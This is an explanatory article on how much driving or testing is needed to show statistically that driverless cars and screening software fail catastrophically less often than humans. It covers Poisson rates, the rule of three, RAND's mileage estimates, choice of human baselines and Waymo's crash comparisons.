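# How Much Evidence It Takes to Show That an AI System Has Fewer Catastrophic Failures Than Humans

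## What it means to beat a human baseline on rare failures

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and software reads mammograms in breast-cancer screening. The usual argument for such systems is that they fail less often than the drivers or doctors who would otherwise do the job. Where failures are common, anyone with decent records can check this fairly quickly. But catastrophic failures, such as a fatal crash or a cancer that nobody spots until it has spread, are rare even among humans, so a system can run for years before there is enough data for a useful comparison.

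Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has driven 50 million miles without a death. That record is very weak evidence that the fleet is less deadly than human drivers. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports 39,254 deaths on American roads that year over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths on average over 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average human driver would therefore have a 55% chance of driving that distance without a death.

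### Rates and the uncertainty around them

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, such as 50 million miles for the fleet or perhaps 100,000 women for a screening programme. Someone has to decide which activity counts. Driverless (or "rider-only") miles are those with no human behind the wheel. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, but a count limited to driverless miles excludes that death because, as NBC Bay Area noted, the car had a safety driver.

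The *event rate* is the number of failures divided by exposure, and the *baseline* is the human event rate that the system has to beat, here 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. The baseline changes over time. The US rate was 1.38 in 2021 and about 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), and an estimated 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. A fleet with 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles would have a rate 28% lower than that of humans in 2021, but only about 2% lower than that of humans in early 2026. The figures for a past year can also be revised slightly. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* (2025) first gave 39,345 deaths and a rate of 1.20 for 2024, and those numbers still circulate.

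The *rate ratio* is the system's rate divided by the baseline. A fleet with 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles has a rate ratio of about 0.5, meaning about half as many deaths over the same distance.

Observed counts jump around by luck, and the standard description of that luck for rare events is the *Poisson model*. If μ is the expected number of events (the true rate times the exposure), the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

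P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With μ = 0.6, this gives the 55% chance of no deaths, a 33% chance of one and a 12% chance of two or more. The model assumes that events are independent and that the rate is constant, or at least properly averaged over the exposure. Deaths slightly violate the independence assumption because one crash can kill several people, so analysts tend to count crashes or vehicles instead.

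A *confidence interval* is the range of true rates consistent with the observed count. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Suppose a fleet records two deaths in 200 million miles. Its observed rate is 1.0 per 100 million miles, slightly better than the human rate of 1.19, but the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 3.6. The fleet's true rate could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth of the human rate to three times it.

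A difference is *statistically significant* at the usual 5% level if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. In practice, this usually means that the 95% interval for the rate ratio excludes 1. The record of 50 million miles without a death is far from significant, because drivers exactly as deadly as humans would match it 55% of the time.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Over 300 million miles, drivers at the human rate would be expected to have 3.6 deaths. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would have a significant result on a one-sided test, because drivers at the human rate would have none only 3% of the time. With even one death the result would not be significant, because those drivers would have one or none 13% of the time. If the fleet's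 true death rate is half the human rate, it has only a 17% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. The study's power is therefore 17%, so it would fail to detect a halving of road deaths five times in six, and adequate power would require far more driving.

A few hundred million miles can be enough to compare a driverless fleet with human drivers, even though Americans drive trillions of miles each year. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, recorded 34 crashes with an airbag deployment over 71.1 million miles, which is 71% below the human rate. It then varied the amount of human driving in the comparison. The reduction would be statistically significant even with only 10 million human miles, and beyond 100 million, further human miles hardly change the confidence interval. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of fleet crashes. A reduction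 would be easier to establish with more fleet crashes recorded over more miles, or with a larger true difference between the rates.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A study with low power will usually find no significant difference, whether or not one exists. For example, the interval for the two deaths in 200 million miles includes the human rate, so the difference is not significant. But this doesn't show that the fleet and the humans are equally safe, because the same data also fit a death rate three times as high as the human rate.

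The national injury statistics have the same problem on a larger scale. NHTSA estimates injuries from a sample of police reports, so its injury figures carry sampling error. From 2023 to 2024, the estimated number of injured cyclists rose by 5.8% and injured pedestrians by 5.0%, but neither increase was statistically significant. The increase for motorcyclists was significant, although at 5.2% it was smaller than the increase for cyclists. When the agency pools pedestrians, cyclists and the other people outside motor vehicles, their 5.7% increase is also significant. The separate results therefore don't show that cycling and walking stayed as safe as before. The pooled test had enough data to detect a change that the separate tests could not.

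Showing that two rates are close requires a test designed for that purpose, with "close" defined in advance. *Superiority* requires the whole interval for the rate ratio to lie below 1. *Non-inferiority* requires it to lie below a margin fixed in advance, say 1.2, which would rule out the system being more than 20% worse. An interval from 0.8 to 1.1 meets the non-inferiority criterion but not the superiority one. The fleet with two deaths, whose interval runs from 0.1 to 3, meets neither.

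The non-inferiority margin deserves as much scrutiny as the result. Applied to all American driving in 2024, a 20 percent margin would have allowed about 7,850 additional deaths. A non-inferiority test makes most sense when the system brings some other benefit. If screening software saves radiologists' time, for example, a screening programme mainly needs to know that using it does not lead to more missed cancers.

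### The ladder of outcomes

"Failure" can mean anything from a scraped bumper to a death, and the rate depends heavily on how severe an event must be to count. The table gives human rates in vehicles involved per million miles. For the national column, 2024 counts from the National Safety Council (NSC), which lists NHTSA's figures beside its own, are divided by the miles driven that year. The city column shows the human benchmarks that Waymo uses.

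| Outcome | United States, 2024 | Waymo's five operating areas |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash, including an estimate of unreported ones | 7.1 | – |
| Police-reported crash | 3.3 | – |
| Crash with any injury | 0.93 | 3.77 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | – | 1.61 |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | – | 0.21 |
| Crash with a death | 0.017 | – |

The columns cover different kinds of driving, so the figures can be compared only within a column. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, give more weight to the dense districts where its taxis operate, and, in the injury row, include a correction for crashes not reported to the police. The figures fall steeply down each column. American vehicles are in roughly 200 police-reported crashes for every fatal one.

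Any contact at all ranks below the table's first row. Operators of driverless vehicles must report even contact that causes minor damage, but human drivers mostly don't report such contact, so the most common events are also the hardest to compare.

The table counts vehicles, which changes the baseline for fatal crashes. The deaths of 2024 occurred in 36,297 crashes involving 55,620 vehicles. Per 100 million miles, there were 1.10 fatal crashes, 1.19 deaths, and 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes. A fleet's record consists of its own vehicles in crashes, so the last figure is the fair comparison. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a Waymo paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, warns that studies often make the mistake of comparing a count of crashes or deaths with a count of vehicles. Using vehicles instead of deaths raises the baseline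 by two fifths. If the imaginary fleet were as deadly as human drivers, its chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash would then be 43% rather than 55%, so a clean record would still be weak evidence.

Being in a fatal crash is also different from causing one. The first death in a crash involving a fully driverless car came in San Francisco in January 2025. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car stopped behind it, and that the crash was not Waymo's fault. In September 2025, a motorcycle crash in Tempe involved a Waymo that was turning right. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's federal filing, lists a fatality but does not establish responsibility. In Dallas in August 2026, police said that a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo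 in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The human baseline includes drivers who were not at fault, so excluding such cases only for driverless cars would bias the comparison in their favor.

In breast cancer screening, too, the more serious outcomes are rarer. Programmes recall tens of women per thousand screened for more tests, and most turn out not to have cancer. Missed cancers are rarer, and harder to count because nobody knows about them at the time. Programmes therefore track interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a negative screen. There are only a few of these per thousand women screened. They are an imperfect measure of missed cancers because some grew after the screen, and some missed cancers are found only at the next round. Death from breast cancer is rarer still and may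 come many years later.

An improvement on one measure of failure need not bring an improvement on another. For example, a mammogram reader, human or machine, can miss fewer cancers simply by recalling more women for further tests. The failures that matter most also provide the least data. With 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, Waymo publishes comparisons for injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries, but not for deaths alone, because it does not yet have enough miles to test them. It has good reason to combine deaths with serious injuries, since counting serious injuries alone would make a system look safer if it turned those injuries into deaths. But the combined figure consists mostly of people who survived.

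### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Safer than humans" can mean that a system has fewer failures on average, that it has fewer catastrophic failures, or that it is safe enough to deploy.

Good evidence that a system has fewer failures on average can come fairly early. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years (a rate ratio of 0.32). The reduction varied by crash type, from 91% for crashes in which the car rear-ended another vehicle to only 40% for those in which it was rear-ended.

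A lower total crash rate does not show that a system has fewer catastrophic failures. Per 100 million miles, American vehicles are in about 332 police-reported crashes, of which 1.7 are fatal. A fleet could cut the total by 68%, to 106, while doubling the fatal crashes to 3.4, because fatal crashes are such a small part of the total. There are reasons to think real fleets are nothing like this. For example, alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024, by NHTSA's count, and a driverless car has no driver to be impaired. But that argument is about the causes of fatal crashes, and the observed crash total does not test it.

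A rate ratio cannot settle whether a system is safe enough to deploy, because that also depends on a judgement about what people should accept. Before releasing new software, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and it uses the crash comparisons afterwards as a check. Beating the average human driver may be too low a bar, since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Scanlon and colleagues accept that a driverless car ought to do at least as well as an unimpaired driver. Where human experts are scarce, beating them may be too high a bar. A screening programme with too few radiologists could reasonably accept software that is merely no worse than they are, if women would otherwise wait months for a result.

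Public arguments often mix these claims. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, questions whether the cars are safer than humans, then adds that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if they are. More miles could settle whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers, but not whether other ways of preventing fatal crashes are better.

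## How much exposure a safety claim needs

The longer a fleet drives without a death, the harder it is to believe that its true death rate is high. The Poisson model puts a number on this. If the true rate is r deaths per mile and the fleet drives n miles, it will have rn deaths on average, and the probability that it has none is

P(0) = e^(−rn)

By convention, analysts rule out any rate that would leave a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives rn = 2.996, and so

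r = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n after n miles without an event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a single death or complication. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of a painkiller, was designed to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000.

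American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its rate is no higher, a fleet needs

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. The requirement moves with the baseline. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 it falls to 252 million miles, and at the estimated rate for early 2026, 1.02, it rises to 294 million. The safer the humans are, the further the machine has to drive. Heavy trucks are a good example, because their drivers are professionals and do much of their driving on relatively safe freeways. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) puts the crash-free distance needed for 99% confidence at 725,000 miles for an automated car and 2.6 million for an automated truck.

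The requirement also depends on the confidence level. With the 2013 baseline, 99% confidence takes 422 million miles and 50% confidence takes 64 million. A 95% level is ambiguous because the interval can be one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, but after zero events the lower end is zero. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the upper end is then a 97.5% bound. That bound is about 3.7/n, which puts the requirement at 338 million miles.

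Published figures differ widely because of choices like these. *Ethical Decision Making* also reports an estimate by Smith of 300 million miles without a fatal crash, at 99% confidence. That figure implies a baseline of about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which suggests that Smith counted vehicles in fatal crashes, not deaths. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives only 30 million miles to show parity with humans. It assumes a baseline of one fatal accident per million hours at 30 miles per hour, about three times the real death rate, and its test is only long enough for humans to have one fatal accident at that rate, not three. A fleet exactly as safe as this lenient baseline would have a 37% chance of passing the test without a fatal accident.

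Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is probably no deadlier than human drivers, and even a much safer fleet could easily fail to do it. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and one with a rate 80% below the human rate would have a 55% chance. The rate would have to be 93% lower for the chance to reach 80%. The record also wouldn't show that the fleet is as safe as human drivers in each place where it operates. If five cities shared the miles equally, the upper bound on the death rate in each would be 5.4 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the human rate.

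### RAND's three calculations

The 275 million figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a widely cited report from the research institute RAND. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance needed to support three kinds of claim, and how long 100 cars would take to cover it driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

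| What the driving has to establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
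| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row is a best case because it assumes the fleet has no reported crashes in 1.6 million miles. Human drivers would have about three over that distance, and nobody expects a real fleet to have none.

Measuring a rate takes far more driving than bounding it. If a fleet has x deaths, the random error in that count is about √x, so the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate to either side. To get this down to 20%, the fleet needs

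x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

and at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles it would take 8.8 billion miles to have them. Precision of 10% would take four times as many deaths and 35 billion miles. A safer fleet needs even longer, because its deaths come more slowly. If its rate were 80% below the human one, it would have to drive 44 billion miles before anyone could state the rate to within 20%.

For the comparison with humans, Kalra and Paddock first found that about 5 billion miles would be enough to make a 20% reduction statistically significant. But that distance gives a power of only 50%, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would fail the test half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles. For a 5% reduction, it would take 215 billion.

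The number of years in the table depends on the assumed fleet size of 100 cars. In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a small fleet is the right assumption when deciding whether to allow mass operation. Assessing the past safety of a system that already operates on a large scale is a different and easier problem. Aviation regulators can see from the statistics that most airliner types have been safe, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it is one of the rare bad ones.

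Waymo reported in June 2026 that it drives more than 4 million miles a week, over nine times as much as the hypothetical fleet in RAND's 2016 study. At 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles takes 16 months, but the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% reduction in deaths would take more than 50 years.

### Testing a count against a known rate

In practice a fleet will have some failures, so a test has to allow for them. Suppose the human rate is known exactly, and human drivers would average μ events over the distance the fleet covers. If the fleet's rate ratio is ρ, it will average ρμ events. The fleet passes the test if its number of events is at or below some cut-off. A fleet no better than humans should pass at most 5% of the time, and a fleet with the hoped-for ρ should pass at least 80% of the time.

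Counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, so the 5% condition puts the cut-off at about μ − 1.645√μ. For 80% power, the cut-off also has to be at least 0.842 standard deviations above the fleet's own average, which is ρμ + 0.842√(ρμ). Setting the two equal and solving for μ gives

μ = [(1.645 + 0.842√ρ) / (1 − ρ)]²

This is equivalent to the power formula in OriginLab's statistical software documentation, *17.9.10.2 Algorithms (PSS: One-Sample Poisson Rate Test)*. μ is about 144 for a 20% reduction (ρ = 0.8) and 6.4 for an 80% reduction (ρ = 0.2).

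The formula approximates event counts with a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few events. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for 1-Sample Poisson Rate* recommends this approximation only for counts above 10. For the 80% reduction, the exact Poisson calculation gives 6.3 expected events at the human rate, with a cut-off of two. Drivers at the human rate would have two or fewer events 5% of the time, while the safer fleet, which averages 1.3, would do so 87% of the time. For the 20% reduction, the exact figure is 141, close to the formula's 144.

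If humans have one event per 100 million miles, it takes 630 million miles to establish the 80% reduction and about 14 billion to establish the 20% reduction. The table gives exact results for four sizes of reduction.

| True reduction in the event rate | Events humans would have on average | Most events the fleet can have and still pass | Miles, at one human event per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
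| 90% | 4.7 | 1 | 470 million |
| 80% | 6.3 | 2 | 630 million |
| 50% | 19.4 | 12 | 1.9 billion |
| 20% | 141 | 121 | 14.1 billion |

The size of the reduction matters so much because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the fleet's failure rate and the human rate. An 80% reduction makes that gap four times as wide as a 20% reduction does, which alone cuts the required exposure by a factor of 16. The safer fleet's failure count also varies less, which raises the factor to about 22.

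A claim that a fleet is much safer than humans is far easier to test than a claim that it is slightly safer. The RAND report stresses that better vehicles are harder to assess, which is true when the goal is to measure their death rate precisely. Showing only that a fleet is safer than humans would take about 580 million miles if it had 80% fewer deaths than RAND's human baseline. Estimating that fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 44 billion miles.

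RAND's formula for the comparison underestimates the miles needed, especially for large reductions. It uses the fleet's lower variability even when calculating how often a fleet no better than humans would pass by luck. For a 20% reduction, correcting this modestly raises RAND's figure from 11 billion miles to 13 billion. For an 80% reduction, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also criticises RAND's use of the bell curve for small numbers of crashes.

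A longer exact test can have less power than a shorter one. Between 630 million and 770 million miles, the cut-off stays at two events, but the fleet has more miles in which to have a third, so its chance of passing drops from 87% to 80%. At about 775 million miles, the cut-off rises to three and the chance jumps to 93%. Test planners should therefore choose a distance just after one of these jumps.

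### What one early death does

Suppose a fleet aims to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one occurs in its first month. The test must now allow for one death instead of zero. The probability of at most one death is e^(−μ)(1 + μ), where μ is the expected number of deaths. This falls to 5% when μ is 4.74, so the requirement rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. A second death raises it to 578 million.

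Under the Poisson model, it makes no difference whether the death comes in the first month or the last. But after an early death, the company may be tempted to keep driving and declare success at 435 million miles. If it would also have declared success after 275 million miles without a death, it has two chances to pass, and a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The company can avoid this by fixing the distance and the cut-off in advance, or by using a stricter threshold each time it checks the results.

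By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, almost RAND's figure, but the rule of three no longer applied because its cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes, in San Francisco and Tempe. The comparison should count vehicles in fatal crashes, for which the 2024 national baseline is 1.69 per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly two such vehicles would need about 373 million miles to show a rate below that.

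### Why more human data soon stops helping

So far the human rate has been treated as a known number, when in fact it is an estimate from a finite amount of human driving. If the fleet has x events and the human sample has y, the relative uncertainty in the rate ratio is roughly

√(1/x + 1/y)

Collecting more human data reduces 1/y but does not change 1/x. OriginLab's *17.9.11.2 Algorithms (PSS: Two-Sample Poisson Rate Test)* has the same structure, with separate terms for each group's exposure.

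In Waymo's comparison of airbag crashes, the fleet had 34. Ten million miles of human driving would include about 16, which would give the comparison an uncertainty of 30%. That would fall to 19% with 100 million miles of human driving, and would still be 17% with unlimited human data. The imbalance is much larger for deaths, where chance error is about half a percent in a national count of 39,254 and about 70% in a fleet's count of two.

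The human baseline is also uncertain in ways that more human data would not fix. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported. Correcting for this raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, which halves the crash-free distance a fleet would need to show it is safer. The baseline also changes over time, as when the traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

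### The 1993 limits on testing software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before developers of driverless cars did. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

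They then worked out what a test of t₀ hours without a failure says about the future. For an observer who starts with no particular belief about the software, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion hours without failure require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. The rule of three gives a similar figure, requiring 3 billion failure-free hours for a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

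To make a stronger safety claim from the same amount of testing, an observer must start with a stronger belief that the system is safe. After 1,000 hours of testing, someone who wants to claim even odds of a million hours without failure must essentially have believed in those odds before the test began. Zhao, Salako and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They found that RAND's figure of 275 million miles could fall to 69 million or rise to 476 million, depending on the strength of the prior evidence.

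Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long it would take to see one failure. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

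Both papers considered fixing each fault as it appears in testing. This brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first and the ones left behind are rare. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 6,380 to 74,364, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for another program. They estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the airliner requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

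Redundancy can support a claim of a much lower failure rate if the redundant programs fail independently, but independence is itself too hard to test. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 3 billion hours. But if joint failures really happened once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than the calculation implies, a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of not showing one. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

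This older argument applies only partly to cars. Butler and Finelli call a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. At 30 miles per hour, human drivers have about one death in 3 million hours, which falls somewhat short of that standard. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would meet it, and could still demonstrate its advantage over humans, because thousands of cars can accumulate hours at the same time and the human baseline is some 300 times less demanding than the airliner requirement. If regulators required cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, as Mobileye's paper imagines, the older argument would apply in full.

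How much testing can show depends on how much of it someone can do. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, complain that people credited them with hard thresholds they had not proposed. Cheaper computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, though the main doubt may then be whether the simulation is accurate.

### Whether proof is the right demand

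Brad Templeton, in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles to test a robocar*, accepts that proving a car slightly safer than humans takes an impractical amount of driving, but thinks such proof is the wrong goal. (Showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 60 billion miles, not one billion.) He argues that a company should have to show before deployment that its car is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver. It should then track the car's record closely and withdraw it if accidents are too frequent.

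Templeton compares this with the treatment of new drivers. No human could pass the test in the RAND report, but teenagers get a licence after a very basic test, even though everyone knows they are more dangerous than experienced drivers. He estimates that the average driver has a police-reported accident only once in 40 to 50 years, so a teenager who has one soon after passing the test is probably a bad driver. Most such teenagers still keep their licences.

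The lower standard requires fewer miles if the fleet is much safer than humans. At one human death per 100 million miles, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths needs about 240 million miles to rule out being twice as deadly as humans, compared with 630 million to show that it is safer. But a fleet that is only as safe as humans needs about 970 million miles to rule out being twice as deadly, and over 17 billion to rule out being 20% worse. Kalra and Paddock similarly suggest that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles, provided that the vehicles are expected to be better than humans.

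The comparison with teenagers is weaker than it looks. Regulators can give a new driver the benefit of the doubt because they have records of millions of earlier teenagers, and one bad driver does limited harm. A new driving system has no comparable record, and every car may have the same fault. Strigini asks whether *this* new type of airliner is one of the bad ones, a question that doesn't arise in a driving test.

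Withdrawing a fleet when its record looks bad works well only if the fleet is far more dangerous than human drivers. If regulators withdrew any fleet with at least two deaths in its first 30 million miles, they would catch a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers 80% of the time, and would wrongly withdraw one that matched human drivers only 4% of the time. But they would catch a fleet twice as deadly just 12% of the time. Reliably detecting a fleet that is twice as deadly takes closer to a billion miles, and Templeton himself points out that the company will have changed the software long before then.

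## Choosing the human driver to compare with

The distance a fleet must drive to show that it crashes less often than humans depends on the human crash rate it has to beat, and published rates vary widely. The table compares a hypothetical driverless fleet in San Francisco, with 3 police-reported crashes per million miles, against six human baselines for 2022. The first five use figures from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), and the sixth comes from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). Waymo employs both teams.

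| Human baseline, 2022 | Rate per million miles | The fleet's rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, United States | 1.86 | 1.62 |
| Vehicles in crashes, United States | 3.29 | 0.91 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 3.43 | 0.87 |
| Passenger vehicles on surface streets | 4.10 | 0.73 |
| The same, San Francisco only | 5.86 | 0.51 |
| The same, weighted by where Waymo drives in the city | 8.08 | 0.37 |

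The fleet's record is the same in every row, but it has 62% more crashes than humans in the first row and 63% fewer in the last. The first row contains an error. The later rows exclude human driving that the fleet does not do. Excluding trucks, buses and motorcycles raises the human crash rate slightly, excluding interstates raises it by 19%, and counting only San Francisco raises it by another 43%.

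Comparing with local drivers can also lower the baseline. On Los Angeles surface streets, 3.39 passenger vehicles per million miles were in police-reported crashes, fewer than nationwide, although California's records may be incomplete.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Waymo explains the error in the first row with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, so the rate is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

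Now suppose a driverless car drives 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet. Its operator records one crash in 100 miles, because the fleet's total doesn't include the other car's miles. The driverless car has done as well as the two human drivers, but compared with a baseline of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, it seems to crash twice as often.

American crashes involve 1.78 vehicles on average, so the mistake makes human drivers look 44% safer than they are.

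Counting injured people per mile causes a different problem, because the injury rate falls as a fleet grows, even if each car crashes as often as before. In a larger fleet, more crashes involve two of the fleet's own cars. Such a crash hurts as many people as a crash with someone else's car, but the miles of both cars count instead of just one.

### Where and when the fleet drives

A city average is a poor baseline for a taxi fleet that spends most of its time downtown. Chen and colleagues therefore divided each city into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate λₛ in each. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by the miles mₛ that Waymo had driven in it:

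baseline = Σ mₛλₛ / Σ mₛ

Suppose human drivers in a city have 2 crashes per million miles in a quiet district and 10 in a dense one. If they do 80% of their driving in the quiet district, their city average is 3.6. For a fleet that does 75% of its driving in the dense district, the human baseline is 8, the rate humans would have if they split their driving the same way. If the fleet has 5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 39% higher than the city average but 38% lower than this baseline.

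Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a southwestern neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the weighted baseline was below the citywide rate. The service then spread to the busy northeast, and by June 2024 the baseline was 38% above the citywide rate, which is also the county rate. A fleet whose crash rate rises during such an expansion may not be driving any worse.

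The Phoenix area shows the same effect. Waymo's earlier Chrysler minivans drove only in suburban Chandler, where the weighted baseline was within 1% of the county average. The Jaguars that replaced them also served downtown Phoenix, and the weighted baseline for them was 14% above the county average.

For fatal crashes, narrowing the baseline to one city leaves much less data to estimate it from. In the 2022 figures from Scanlon and colleagues, there were 1.8 passenger vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets nationally, and 3.95 in San Francisco. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 166 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than the national rate, but only 76 million for the San Francisco rate. However, the San Francisco rate comes from just 34 vehicles. Its 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 5.5, so the requirement could be anywhere from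 54 million to 110 million miles. Weighting by cell adds more uncertainty. Chen and colleagues estimate that it raises San Francisco's fatal-crash baseline by 10%, with a 90% interval from a 12% reduction to a 34% increase.

Time of day matters too. Waymo drove 40% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when humans drive 24% of theirs and crash more often per mile. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the baseline by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes, but lowered it by 2% for fatal ones, again with wide uncertainty.

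Those figures relied on human mileage from 2016. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used newer traffic data from four counties. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human crash rates were 2.7 to 6.2 times the overall average, depending on the place and crash severity. Baselines matched for both place and time were 1.41 to 1.71 times those for all drivers.

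Whether to match the time of day depends on the purpose of the comparison. Part of the late-night risk presumably comes from drunk drivers, so matching puts more of them into the baseline. That is right if the robotaxi's passengers would otherwise have driven themselves home from a bar, but it makes the baseline too easy to beat if they would have taken a taxi with a sober driver.

Nobody can yet adjust properly for weather, because nobody records how many miles humans drive in fog or heavy rain. Waymo's cars stop operating when fog, rain or blowing sand gets too bad, while human crashes in those conditions stay in the baseline. This favors Waymo, though probably not by much in cities where such weather is rare.

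### Crashes that humans do not report

Driverless operators have had to report even minor damage, but human crashes enter the records only if they meet a local threshold, which is $1,000 of damage in California, $300 of damage in Arizona, and a vehicle being towed away in Pennsylvania. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries go unreported, even when they meet the threshold. To correct for this, analysts divide the number of reported crashes by the share reported, which multiplies property-damage crashes by about 2.5 and injury crashes by about 1.5.

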